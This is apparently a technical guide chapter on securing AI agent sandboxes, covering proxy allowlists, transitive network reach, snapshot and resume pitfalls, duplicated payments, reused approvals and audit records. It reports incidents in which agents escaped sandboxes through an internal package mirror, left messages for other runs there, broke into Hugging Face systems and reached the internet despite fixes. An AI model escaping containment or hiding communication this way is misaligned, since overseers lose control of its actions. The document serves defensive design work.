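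### How a filtering proxy works

The safest default for outbound traffic is to block everything except connections to an allowlist of named destinations. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to networking. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, a Managed Agents sandbox with "limited" networking and no further settings can't contact any host.

A filtering proxy usually enforces the allowlist. It runs outside the sandbox and makes connections for the programs inside. Suppose a script wants a package from `pypi.org`, the public registry for the Python language:

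1. The script sends its request to the proxy. In Claude Code's local sandbox, commands have no other way to the internet, because Anthropic gives them only a socket (a communication channel) that leads to the proxy.
2. The proxy reads the host name in the request and looks for it on the allowlist.
3. If the name isn't there, the proxy refuses the request. In Managed Agents, the error names the blocked host, so the model can tell a refusal from a broken connection.
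4. If the name is there, the proxy looks up the host's address, connects to it and passes data in both directions.

Some proxies prompt a person to approve connections to unlisted hosts. Claude Code's local proxy prompts the user, and NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes how NemoClaw sends each such request to an operator. The operator sees the destination but often can't tell what a script would send there, and frequent requests make the operator less attentive, as permission prompts do.

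The proxy is useful only if programs can't go around it. Many programs learn about a proxy from environment variables, which a script can delete. Pluto Security found that deleting them in Managed Agents didn't bypass the proxy, because the container couldn't look up host names directly and a firewall blocked direct connections. It also found that the platform had added six hosts for Anthropic's own infrastructure to the customer's allowlist. A firewall may not cover every program. GitHub warns that its Copilot coding agent's firewall covers processes the agent starts from its shell tool, but not MCP servers or configured set-up steps.

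Name lookups need the same control. To contact a host by name, a program normally queries a name server for the host's numerical address. If that server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. A script could therefore leak a supplier's price by putting it into an invented name under an attacker's domain and looking up that name. The attacker would receive the price even though the sandbox never connected to the attacker's machine. Developers can prevent this by leaving lookups to the proxy, which checks each name before looking it up. The proxy can also record the names. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* listed an audit trail of requested host names among the functions of the proxy for Claude Code's cloud sessions.

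### What an allowlist entry permits

Docker, which makes container software, warns that its sandbox proxy doesn't inspect the content of traffic, and that allowing `github.com` allows everything on that site, including material that users post. A misled agent could publish the suppliers' prices in a public repository there without contacting any host outside the allowlist.

Allowing a wildcard domain opens even more destinations. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* tells customers to list the exact host name of the Amazon storage bucket where its cloud coding agents upload screenshots and videos. A wildcard for the region's storage would open every bucket there, including one that an attacker rents. GitLab's optional list of well over a hundred recommended domains for its agents includes a similar wildcard, `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, though GitLab warns that the list could let data out.

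The same allowlist entry can also mean different things in different products. In Managed Agents, `example.com` matches only that host. In GitHub's firewall for Copilot, it also matches every subdomain, so a developer who copies a list from Managed Agents to Copilot may allow more hosts than she intended.

Some proxies can apply narrower rules. GitHub's can limit access to one path on a site, and Docker's can also match the request's method, which indicates whether a program is trying to fetch, send or delete something. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that runs the developer's own code on each request and can log, change or cancel it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* recommends allowing only necessary methods, and developers can restrict Codex to the three that normally only read data. This stops ordinary uploads, but a script can still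 put data in the web address it requests. Anthropic also notes that on some sites, fetching an address changes something.

### Transitive reach

The services on an allowlist can contact other systems. An agent's transitive reach is everything it can affect through those services, and a developer can work it out by drawing a directed graph. Each node in the graph is a program, a machine or a data store. A one-way arrow, called an edge, runs from A to B if A can send B something that B acts on. B might carry out a request immediately, or later pick up a file that A left for it.

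The agent can reach every node that a chain of edges connects it to, starting from the sandbox. The allowlist contains only the nodes one edge away. To find the rest, the developer adds everything that the listed services can contact, then everything those nodes can contact, and continues until a round adds nothing new. If s is the sandbox and N(X) is the set of nodes that the members of X have edges to, then the allowlist is R₁ = N({s}) and each round computes Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ N(Rₖ). The transitive reach is the first Rₖ that equals Rₖ₊₁.

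Suppose the contract agent's developer had allowed three internal services. One is a package mirror, which keeps copies of public packages. Another converts PDF files to text, and the third is a ticket system where the agent can report unreadable contracts. The edges are:

```
sandbox        -> package mirror, PDF converter, ticket system
package mirror -> public registry, any other internet address
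PDF converter  -> document store
ticket system  -> mail server
mail server    -> suppliers' mailboxes
```

The allowlist has three entries, but the agent can reach eight nodes. The mirror's server has unrestricted internet access. The converter uses its own document-store account to fetch documents by number. The ticket system emails anyone named in a ticket.

If the converter's account can read the whole store, the agent may be able to read the 47,799 files that the developer deliberately did not mount. It could use the ticket system to send one supplier's prices to another.

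The developer now adds a firewall rule that lets the mirror contact only the public registry. This removes the edge from the mirror to other internet addresses. The table compares that change with two alternatives:

| Edges removed | Nodes reached | Where the prices could still go |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Any internet address, or suppliers' mailboxes |
| Mirror to other internet addresses | 7 | Suppliers' mailboxes |
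| Ticket system to mail server | 6 | Any internet address |
| Both | 5 | The registry, but only as hints in package names |

The sandbox's allowlist is the same in all four rows. Removing an edge helps only if no other path leads to the same node. For example, if the converter fetched pictures from web addresses in the documents, the agent could still reach the internet after the change to the mirror.

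The graph doesn't show how much can pass along each edge, and it is only as accurate as the developer's assumptions about each service. The mirror's software is meant to contact only the registry, but someone who takes over the mirror can use any connection its server has. The central point of GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) is that a workload that can take over an allowed destination can also reach whatever that destination can reach. The developer should therefore draw an edge for every connection each server's network permits, including those the software isn't supposed to use. InfoQ (2026) adds that an agent, unlike conventional software, can reason about how to exploit an approved service.

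Tools that run outside the sandbox open other network paths, since a misled model can call them. In Managed Agents, the web search and page fetching tools run on Anthropic's servers. Limited networking applies its allowlist to these tools too, but a self-hosted environment does not apply one to them. An agent could therefore still fetch web pages even if a company blocks all traffic from its own sandbox.

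### OpenAI's package service in July 2026

The incident that led to the break-in at Hugging Face followed a path like the one through the mirror. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI says that each training or test run had its own isolated container with a shell, Python and sometimes a browser. The company controlled the network boundary separately from the container. It intended some runs to have no internet access and let others fetch web content through a central cache. To install packages, the containers contacted internal mirrors instead of public registries. One mirror ran JFrog's Artifactory.

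OpenAI used the mirror so that runs could install what they needed with less direct contact with the outside, and to make installation more reliable. But the mirror's server could also connect to the internet, and agents exploited flaws in its software to get out. Some of them then compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

Agents also used the mirror to communicate between runs, and they didn't need a flaw to do it. OpenAI had given them shared credentials that let them write files to the mirror as well as download packages. In May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the mirror asking for it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own, until the notes formed a message board. A graph of this network would connect the mirror to the internet and to every sandbox whose agent reads the mirror's contents, but a developer checking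 one run's allowlist would have seen only a package service.

After the mirror failed in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new runs and restricted the requests that agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages in an internal Artifactory service and had reached the internet again. The fixes blocked particular methods, but the service could still store what agents wrote and connect to the internet.

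An unreleased research model did most of the break-in, during a test of hacking ability for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, so the break-in doesn't show how often an ordinary agent would do the same. However, one of the earlier attempts came from an agent that had been asked to complete a spreadsheet. The task referred to files on Google Drive that the agent couldn't open, so it tried, unsuccessfully, to reach them through the mirror. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent looked for a way out just because files were missing, which happens often in ordinary work.

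### The redesigned network

OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access is insufficient when a run can reach shared services with connections of their own. Its new design for research has four main network rules:

- **No direct or transitive internet access for high-risk runs.** They may use only a service that supplies cached internet content, and only for specific workflows that need it. Other research runs can use this service too, but need case-by-case permission, including for live pages.
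- **Two independent network layers.** One set of controls applies at the sandbox and another at the cluster of machines that runs it.
- **Hardened supporting services.** OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any service that these runs can still contact, so that it can't offer a less protected route.
- **Boundaries that workloads can't alter.** Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the rules, and further controls are meant to stop a run or a compromised service from changing its own boundary or creating a new path.

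High-risk code also has to run in virtual machines, and OpenAI monitors approved connections for intrusions, data leaving and unusual volumes of traffic.

The rule about boundaries supports the other three. A developer who counts reachable nodes assumes the edges won't change. If the mirror's administrator account could also edit the firewall, an attacker who took over the mirror could add edges. Similarly, two layers protect better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If the same program generates both sets of rules from one list, a wrong entry in the list opens both layers.

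The cached service is still a node in the graph. It has to reject anything the runs try to store, or they could use it as another message board. When it fetches a live page, it also sends the requested address to an outside server, so an agent could send data out by putting it in the address.

The new controls didn't close every gap. In September, an agent training in a supposedly offline environment gained internet access and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

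Smaller companies can adopt much of this without rebuilding their networks. GitLab suggests blocking the parts of a package mirror that ordinary downloads never use, such as its administration pages, and limiting the mirror's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. It also recommends monitoring the mirror. This is easier than monitoring most services because a mirror's normal traffic is short connections and small downloads, so a large outgoing transfer stands out. If an untrusted workload can contact an internal service, the company should protect that service as if it were exposed to the internet. GitLab thinks existing controls still work, and cites OpenAI's observation that an agent's privileges and connections still limit what it can do.

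### Default network policies

Many developers keep the settings a product comes with, and these differ a great deal. The table compares GitLab's agents with Claude Code's cloud sessions and Cursor's cloud agents:

| Product | Default outbound access | Still reachable under tighter settings |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Four destinations | The same four |
| Claude Code, cloud sessions | Package registries and other listed domains | GitHub through a separate proxy, connected MCP services, and hosts for which the user has stored a secret |
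| Cursor, cloud agents | Any host | Cursor's own services and code-hosting providers |

GitLab's four destinations are `localhost`, `host.docker.internal`, the customer's GitLab site and the service that coordinates GitLab's agents. Administrators can't remove them. The list of recommended domains, which includes the package registries, is off by default.

This is the strictest default of the three if the sandbox starts, but four destinations can still give the agent access to many machines. `localhost` refers to the machine running the program, and `host.docker.internal` usually refers to the computer hosting the container, so the agent may be able to reach any service listening there. The GitLab site stores code and starts automated jobs. If the agent has permission to start a job, that job may run on a machine with wider network access than the sandbox.

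GitLab lets a project allow extra domains through a file in its own repository, where the agent edits code, so the agent might be able to change its own network limits. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* relies on branch protection and approval of proposed changes to guard that file. An administrator can choose a stricter mode in which the file can block more domains but can't allow any. This is closer to OpenAI's rule, because an agent that changed the file couldn't widen its access by doing so.

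In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the user can turn off access to package registries, but some traffic bypasses the allowlist. Anthropic routes MCP connector traffic through its own servers, and storing a secret for a host generally also gives the session access to that host. Anthropic's GitHub proxy, a good example of a hardened supporting service, serves requests only for repositories attached to the session and blocks branch deletions, but it doesn't limit which branches the agent can update.

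By default, Cursor lets an agent install whatever it needs without configuration. The agent also runs all terminal commands without asking, and Cursor warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent upload code to a malicious site. For private databases, Cursor suggests a tunnel that makes the database appear at `localhost` inside the agent's environment. A reviewer who sees only `localhost` wouldn't know that the agent can contact a company database.

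Defaults can also vary within one company. According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, Managed Agents environments that developers created through the API in June 2026 had unrestricted networking by default, while those created through Claude Studio had limited networking. Developers therefore have to check the setting for each environment.

### The cost of cached and offline packages

The simplest way to keep a package mirror from becoming a route out of the sandbox is to finish installing packages before the agent starts, so that it needs neither a registry nor a mirror while it works. For Codex's cloud tasks, OpenAI runs the set-up scripts with full internet access and then, by default, turns the connection off when the agent takes over. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex can also resume a cached container, with an optional maintenance script to update it.

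An offline agent, however, can't install a package it didn't know it would need. When Codex runs on a programmer's own computer, it also blocks the network by default, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside the Codex sandbox* that this prevents legitimate downloads. An agent repairing an old program may learn that a package is missing only when the program fails to build, and installing that package may reveal that another is missing. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each of twelve packages, the approvals add two hours to the job.

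Saved packages also become outdated. An image from three months ago lacks the security fixes released since then, so somebody has to rebuild it regularly and check that the agent's scripts still run. But waiting briefly before adopting new versions can be useful, because it gives others time to notice a malicious one.

Opening the registries avoids most of this work. Finding the right domains by hand can take trial and error, so OpenAI offers a preset allowlist, but it includes domains as broad as `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. For an agent that must discover its dependencies as it goes, a live mirror is a reasonable compromise if it can contact only the registries it copies. Each run should have its own download-only credentials, which removes the easiest way for runs to exchange messages. The agent should also work without confidential data where possible, since even download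 requests can leak some of it.

Installing packages offline is little trouble for the contract agent because it needs only one, and the developer downloads a fixed version of it through the mirror before she mounts the contracts. The sandbox where the agent reads the contracts can therefore have an empty allowlist. The model can still use the payment and letter-search tools on the company's server, so the developer sets limits on those too and makes sure that neither can send anything to an outside address.

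### Preview links and exposed ports

Sometimes an agent's result is a running program, such as a web application or an interactive report, rather than a file. A person can inspect it only if the sandbox accepts outside connections. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the agent starts the program inside the sandbox, the software that manages the sandbox exposes the port, and the developer's application shares or inspects the resulting web address. Who can open the address and when it stops working depend on the sandbox provider, so the developer has to check both.

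With the weakest kind of preview link, anyone who has the address can open the page. A long random address is hard to guess, but people forward links, and browsers and chat programs store them. It is safer to make visitors sign in and to check that each one is allowed to see that particular page. Anthropic describes sandboxes from the provider Daytona that stay accessible during a session through an authenticated preview address or through SSH, which gives a person a command line on the machine. These two permissions are very different, and a manager who needs to read a report doesn't need a command line in the sandbox that produced it.

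The program behind the port also determines how much a visitor can do. A simple page may display only one file, but a carelessly configured web server may expose every file in the workspace. OpenAI mentions notebooks, which are documents that run code, among the programs a developer might expose. A visitor with full access to a notebook can generally run commands in the sandbox and read everything the agent can. Visitors who can enter text that the agent later reads can also attempt a prompt injection.

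A preview can extend the agent's transitive reach because scripts in the page run in the browser on the manager's computer, which may be able to reach the internet and the company's internal sites even though the sandbox can't. The developer should serve the page from a separate domain, so that it doesn't share a login with the approval page, and have the browser block the page's connections to other sites.

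The port should close once it is no longer needed. A live preview works only while the program behind it is running, so a two-day review gives visitors two days to exploit any flaw in that program. The contract agent's sandbox needs no exposed port, because the manager reads the inspected copy on the company's server, behind the company's normal login.

If the manager wanted to sort and filter the figures, the developer could start a second sandbox containing only the finished report and a small program to display it. This sandbox would have no outbound network access and no copies of the contracts, and the link to it would require the manager's login. The harness would close the port as soon as she approved or rejected the report, or after two days if she did neither, and the agent could not reopen it.

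## What is saved when a run pauses, and how it resumes

The word "session" means different things in different products. At Anthropic, a session is the append-only log of a run. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a "sandbox session" is one live sandbox, while a plain "Session" holds the message history of a conversation, and OpenAI warns readers not to confuse the two. OpenAI's hosted Agents API also has sessions. E2B, which rents out sandboxes, says OpenAI keeps the agent's session state in its own cloud while the agent's commands run in an E2B sandbox. If a service offers to keep the contract agent's session for the two days the manager needs, the developer has to find out whether it will keep the log, the message history or the sandbox with its files.

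"Snapshot" is also ambiguous. In OpenAI's SDK, it means saved workspace files. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes E2B snapshots that also capture the memory of running programs. Daytona, another sandbox provider, uses the word for a ready-made template from which customers create sandboxes.

### What each kind of saved state restores

| Saved state | What it restores | What it omits |
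|---|---|---|
| Run state | The conversation, pending approvals, the position in the run, and the details needed to find its sandbox | The workspace files |
| Serialised sandbox session | The connection to one particular sandbox and the files still in it | The conversation and the approvals |
| Snapshot | Workspace files, placed in a fresh sandbox | Mounted storage, entries marked ephemeral, running programs, the conversation |
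| Session log | The history of model calls, tool calls and results | Files, apart from any text that appeared in a result |

OpenAI added snapshots to its SDK so that an agent wouldn't lose its work when a container expired or crashed, or when someone paused the run. The contract run needs both a snapshot and the run state to continue, because the snapshot has the draft report and the extracted price tables, which the run state doesn't fully include, and only the run state records that the manager's approval is pending.

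The log helps rebuild the conversation. Anthropic's harness can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. But reading in the log that a script saved four hundred tables doesn't restore the tables.

Restoring files without restoring running programs can also leave the two out of sync. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes coding agents that undo file edits with Git while a background process in the sandbox continues from the later state. If a preview server had already loaded Tuesday's draft into memory, restoring Monday's file might not change what the server displayed.

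### How OpenAI's SDK chooses a sandbox

When a run starts or resumes, OpenAI's SDK decides which sandbox to use in this order:

1. If the developer passes in a live sandbox session, the run uses it.
2. Otherwise, if the run is resuming from run state, the SDK reconnects to the sandbox recorded there.
3. Otherwise, if the developer supplies a serialised sandbox session, the SDK reconnects to that one.
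4. Otherwise, the SDK creates a fresh sandbox from the manifest supplied for this run, or from the agent's default manifest if she supplied none.

Manifests and snapshots take effect only when the SDK creates a fresh sandbox. So if the developer resumes from run state and supplies a new manifest, the SDK reconnects to the old sandbox and doesn't apply the manifest.

She can still combine saved approvals with a fresh sandbox by creating the sandbox from the new manifest and passing it in when she resumes the run. This works because a live session takes precedence over the one in the run state.

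### Four ways through the two-day pause

Suppose the contract agent finishes its draft on Monday morning. The harness stores an inspected copy on the company's server and sends the manager an approval request, which she grants on Wednesday.

If the developer left the sandbox running, the agent could continue immediately, with every file and program in place. But the company would pay for two idle days, and a malicious package could keep reading the contracts, including any that staff added on Tuesday. A crash would also lose whatever the harness hadn't saved elsewhere.

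She could instead stop the sandbox and save its serialised session. By default, Daytona's integration with the SDK deletes the sandbox when a session ends, but the `pause_on_exit` setting makes it stop the sandbox and keep its files and installed packages. On Wednesday, the SDK uses the saved sandbox ID to find and restart the sandbox. If the sandbox has expired or been deleted, the SDK creates a new one from the saved configuration. Daytona's sample code detects this by comparing the old and new IDs. The contract agent's harness should do the same, then check that the price tables are present before the agent relies on them.

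With a snapshot, she could delete Monday's sandbox. Wednesday's sandbox would start with the saved draft and tables, and the manifest would reattach the contracts folder. If a supplier's contract changed on Tuesday, the agent would have the new contract text but an old price table. The harness can detect this by recording each contract's version when the agent reads it and comparing versions before the run continues.

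The simplest choice is to keep only the inspected report and the log, as OpenAI's code-migration example does when it deletes each sandbox and keeps the results on the host. If the manager approves the report, the harness sends the stored copy without needing a sandbox. If she asks for a change, the harness starts a new run with the report and her comments. The agent may have to extract the tables again, but that takes minutes, so the contract developer chooses this approach. Keeping the workspace is more worthwhile when an agent has spent three days on a calculation.

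### Why a new manifest doesn't narrow an old sandbox

Suppose that on Tuesday the legal department restricts access to twelve contracts because of a dispute. The developer moves the other 388 into a separate folder and changes the manifest to mount only that folder. If the harness then resumes Monday's sandbox, the agent can still read the twelve contracts through the old mount. The manifest in the company's code looks correct, so a reviewer could easily miss the problem.

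Passing in the old sandbox while it's still live doesn't help, because OpenAI's SDK can add certain files to a running sandbox on resumption but can't remove existing entries, add or change mounts, or change the environment variables, users and groups. Daytona's replacement for an expired sandbox has the same weakness, because it uses the configuration saved on Monday.

To narrow an existing sandbox's access, the company has to restrict that access at its source. It can remove the storage account's permission to read the twelve contracts, so that further requests to the store for them fail even if the manifest allows them. If the agent uses a token to contact a service, the company can revoke the token. Both steps are easier if each run has its own storage account and tokens.

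Withdrawing access doesn't erase what the agent has already read. Contract text may remain in `working/`, in a snapshot of that directory, or in the mount software's cache. It may also be in the model's conversation, which the harness would restore with the run state. If the developer combines a fresh sandbox with Monday's run state, the files are gone but the model may still have their text. If the twelve contracts must play no further part in the work, she has to start a new run from the tightened manifest, without the old conversation or snapshot, and remove anything derived from those contracts from the draft.

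### When saved parts don't fit together

Wu and colleagues tested how often restoring an agent causes problems. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems (1,735 runs in total). LangGraph and CrewAI save the harness's state. Hermes and Cline mainly save workspace files, though Cline can also restore the task history. E2B saves the sandbox's files and memory. For each run, the researchers picked one saved point at random, restored it with the system's own mechanism, and repeated the later work when necessary.

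The table gives the number of runs, out of 347 per system, in which they confirmed each problem:

| Problem after restoring | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State inside the system was missing or from another time | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 |
| The restored parts contradicted one another | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 |
| Something outside the system had changed | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 |
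| Repeating the work gave a different result | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 |
| An outside action had happened, but the restored state had no record of it | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 |

Wu and colleagues counted a difference if it could change the outcome of the task, and models often give different results when they repeat work, so these numbers aren't rates of actual harm. The numbers in the last row are low partly because few of the tasks acted on outside services. The systems save at different moments, so Wu and colleagues don't treat the results as a ranking. They used a model for much of the analysis, but report that 98.7% of its findings held up when people checked them. They also built attacks from 30 of the confirmed problems, and all 30 worked.

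E2B avoided the first two problems because it saves files and memory together. Some of that benefit is lost when the harness runs outside the sandbox, because the sandbox's snapshot doesn't include the harness's run state. The developer can keep the run state and the sandbox consistent by saving both while no command is running and recording the snapshot's identifier in the run state.

If the workspace and the run state are restored from different points, an old check can be applied to the wrong version of a file. Suppose the contract agent removes a misplaced supplier total and the harness records that the report has passed inspection. Someone then restores an earlier workspace but keeps the newer run state. The misplaced total is back, but the run state still marks the report as inspected. Storing a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) with the inspection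 result prevents this, because the restored file's hash won't match the stored one.

Phrases whose meaning depends on something outside the saved state cause a related problem. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 of them in their runs, and the most common was "now", with 222 occurrences. If the contract agent's task is to list the contracts in force "today", the answer may change between Monday and Wednesday, so the harness should put the actual date in the task.

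### Payments that go out twice

Restoring an agent's saved state doesn't undo what the agent has done in the outside world since the save. Suppose the company has another agent that pays supplier invoices. The harness saves the agent's state after the manager approves invoice 8841 but before the agent pays it. The agent then sends the payment and the bank accepts it, but the harness crashes before recording the payment. When the harness restores the saved state, the invoice appears unpaid and the agent pays it again.

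Recording the payment before sending it creates the opposite risk. If the harness crashes between the two steps, the restored state shows a payment that never went out, and the supplier goes unpaid.

Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and deliberately caused a failure between the two steps every time. Acting before recording led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 workflows, and recording before acting did so in 93, so changing the order can't solve the problem. Because every failure was deliberate, the results don't measure how often such badly timed crashes occur.

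The usual remedy is a unique request identifier, which the caller attaches to the payment and the bank records. If a second request arrives with the same identifier, the bank returns the first result without paying again. This works only if the caller reuses the identifier when it retries, which a language model may not do.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with the Claude Code program running the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank that rejected repeated identifiers. The harness saved a checkpoint before a transfer and restored it after the transfer went through, and the agent then tried again. In all 10 trials, the transfer went through twice because the model had written a new identifier for the second attempt. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. This is a small test with one model, but the mechanism is clear. Setting the model's randomness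 to zero doesn't reliably prevent it from writing a new identifier, since hardware rounding differences can still change the output.

The harness should therefore create the identifier from something that survives a restore, such as the invoice number in `pay-invoice-8841`. A random number generated after the checkpoint would be lost with the rest of the later state. If the second request has the same identifier but a different amount, the payment service should refuse it and leave the decision to a person. The developer also needs to find out how long the service stores identifiers, because a two-day pause may last longer than that.

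Some services don't accept identifiers. For these, the harness can check for an existing payment before it retries, or keep its own record of outside actions in a store that isn't rolled back with the run. If neither gives a clear answer, it should ask a person.

Zheng and colleagues propose a more flexible check, in which a second model compares each new request with a log of earlier actions. If the new request is equivalent to an earlier one, the check would return the old result. If it is different, the check would block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. They hadn't built this when they published the paper, and they acknowledge that an attacker might mislead the second model. An identifier based on the invoice number is safer for routine payments because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

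### One approval used several times

Restoring a run can also bring back an approval that was already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's permission to delete one customer's data. The agent deletes it, which uses up a one-time approval token. The employee then restores the agent to the point just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. In their test, a service that checked only the token's signature accepted the reused token in both attempts. A service that kept its own list of used tokens rejected it. Zheng and colleagues also cite a bug report in which a single-use token for HashiCorp Vault, a store for secrets, reappeared after someone restored a snapshot.

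One approval can cause several actions even if the run doesn't go back to an earlier point. Suppose the manager clicks "approve" and a network fault causes the company's server to deliver her answer twice. Two harness processes load the same paused run, and both find a valid approval. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) reports tests, run without a language model, in which several processes resumed one pause at the same time. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action, and in the other four, at least 93% did. The risk was greater when the approved step took longer, because a second process had more time to start.

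In Khan's fix, each process must claim the approval in a shared database before it does anything else, and the database grants only one claim. In each of ten repetitions with this check, one process went ahead and the rest stopped. Khan, an independent researcher, was testing his own fix and hadn't made the code public when the paper appeared, so other people still have to confirm the results.

Developers can't assume that an agent framework handles any of this for them. Khan compared five and found that no two behaved alike. LlamaIndex Workflows comes with a warning that it may repeat earlier steps, so developers should make them safe to repeat. According to its documentation, CrewAI doesn't repeat completed work, but the tested version did. LangGraph didn't repeat completed tasks after a planned pause, but it repeated some after a crash. Also, when someone went back to a pause and gave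 a different answer, LangGraph saved the new answer but kept using the old one. This could be a serious mistake if the person had changed "approve" to "reject".

An approval should therefore cover one exact action and expire after a set time, and the service that carries out the action should record that the approval has been used. If someone rewinds a run to an earlier point, the harness should discard the approvals for irreversible actions saved at that point and ask again, showing the person what has already happened. After an ordinary pause, the harness needs to ask again only if something relevant has changed. For the contract agent, the approval includes the hash of the inspected report, so the manager has to approve again if the report changes.

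### What a snapshot may carry along

Saved state can preserve a secret long after the run that used it. By default, OpenAI's SDK saves the environment values in a manifest along with the sandbox's state, so if the developer put the payment key among those values, it would be saved too. Daytona's sample code writes that state to an ordinary JSON file, which someone might back up or copy without realising that it contains a key.

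Marking an environment variable as `ephemeral: true` keeps its value out of the saved state. Daytona's integration applies ephemeral variables again when the sandbox resumes.

The ephemeral setting covers only entries in the manifest. According to Daytona, the saved workspace otherwise includes every file created during the run. If a package writes an access token to its own configuration file, or a script saves its settings after a crash, the snapshot will contain those files even if the original environment value was ephemeral. OpenAI also advises against saving generated mount configuration, which may include a storage key. The SDK leaves ephemeral paths out of its snapshots, so the developer can mark the directories where programs write such files as ephemeral. She can test this by putting a fake key in the sandbox, taking a snapshot and searching it for the key.

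A snapshot that includes memory is harder to clean. A running program usually has its environment variables in memory, so an E2B snapshot can contain a key that was never in a file, and leaving out a directory won't remove it. E2B keeps these snapshots until someone deletes them, and one snapshot can start many sandboxes, each with its own copy of the key. If a key might be in a snapshot, the company should revoke it, as it should after any suspected leak.

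The contract agent has no keys in its sandbox, but a snapshot would still contain supplier prices in `working/` and payment totals in `reference/`. Anyone who could open the snapshot could read these figures without permission to use the document store or the payment service. The developer avoids this by not taking a snapshot. If the extraction took days and she needed one, she would give it the same access restrictions as the contracts and have the harness delete it once the manager had decided.

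## What the records of a run can and cannot prove

If the harness deletes a snapshot once the manager has decided, nobody can steal it, but nobody can examine it later either. Suppose a supplier complains months afterwards that the contract agent leaked its prices. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to establish what happened, has only the records that the company kept. She will want to know what instructions the agent received, what it read, what it did, whose authority it used and who approved the result. No single record answers all of this:

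| Question | Records that can answer it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What instructions did the agent receive? | The session log, if it includes the messages exactly as the model received them | Why the model acted as it did |
| What did it read? | The session log for text that reached the model, and the storage service's access log for files that scripts opened | What a script did with a file's contents |
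| What did it do? | The session log for tool calls, and the logs of the host, the network and outside services for their effects | Actions that bypassed every recorder |
| Whose authority did it use? | The identity system's record of tokens issued to the run, and the log of the service that accepted them | Which run acted, if several share a credential |
| Who approved the result? | An approval record that names the account and the exact file | What the person understood, or whether someone else was using the account |

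A reader can't answer these questions from the sandbox's settings. For example, an empty allowlist shows that the developer meant to block every connection, but only a network log from the run can show whether any got through.

Companies also make general claims, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim like this until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

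In Zhao's example, the policy requires a person to approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment before an agent sends an external email. The agent's chat window records that a user confirmed one email, but the server that issues permissions has no grant for it. If the server's log is complete, this email refutes the claim that every external email had the required grant. Confirming the claim takes much more work, because the auditor needs a record that is certain to include every external email, such as the mail gateway's log, and must match each one to a grant. If the company has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, the verdict is "undecidable", because a missing entry doesn't prove that nobody gave approval. Zhao invented these records for teaching and hasn't tested the method on a real agent.

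### Keeping the log away from the agent

A record in the workspace is weak evidence because the agent's own code can change it. OpenAI's Agents SDK has an optional memory feature that condenses earlier runs into notes for later ones. By default, it stores the notes in `memories/` and the records of each run in `sessions/`, both inside the workspace. This suits the memory feature, because the agent has to be able to search its notes, but a malicious package could delete its own traces from `sessions/`, and a misled model could rewrite them. If these files disagree with a log kept outside the sandbox, the auditor should trust the outside log.

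The outside log also has to be separate from the model's context, because the harness may replace older messages in the context with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic keeps the full events in the log, since nobody can know in advance which details a later step will need.

However, the full log can mislead an auditor about what was in the model's context. Suppose the contract agent's instructions include "never show one supplier another supplier's totals", and compaction drops that line on the second day. The instruction is still in the log, so an auditor might conclude that the model failed to follow it, when it was no longer in the context. In Anthropic's design, the harness can also transform events before passing them to the model. A developer who wants a record of the model's input should therefore save each request as sent, or at least every summary and the point at which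 it replaced the original messages.

### What happens inside one logged command

A Managed Agents session records the model calls, the tool calls and their results, and Anthropic writes in its June 2026 account of the system that "a whole run can be reconstructed from its session at any point". But the session doesn't record everything a command does. When the contract agent runs `python extract_tables.py contracts/`, the log contains only the command and whatever text the script printed. It has no entries for the four hundred files the script opened, or for anything the package did without printing a message.

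To fill this gap, the developer needs records from the machine itself. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, to read the agent's encrypted traffic with the model and watch system calls. An investigator can then connect a model's reply to the files and programs it affected. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentSight loses this connection if the action happens later or passes to an unrelated program. For example, a script might save a file that a scheduled job runs at midnight. AgentLoupe labels files and network connections with the original model call, so the label is still there when the midnight job opens the file.

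These tools suit code that shares the host's kernel. The contract agent runs in a microVM, which has its own kernel, so a recorder in the host's kernel can't record most of what the agent's programs do. The developer could put the recorder inside the microVM, but code that took over the microVM could switch it off. She can more safely record what crosses the microVM's boundary, namely files fetched from storage and attempted network connections, but these records are less detailed. The software that mounts the storage may fetch files that the script never uses, and a network log usually shows the destination and volume of encrypted traffic but not its content.

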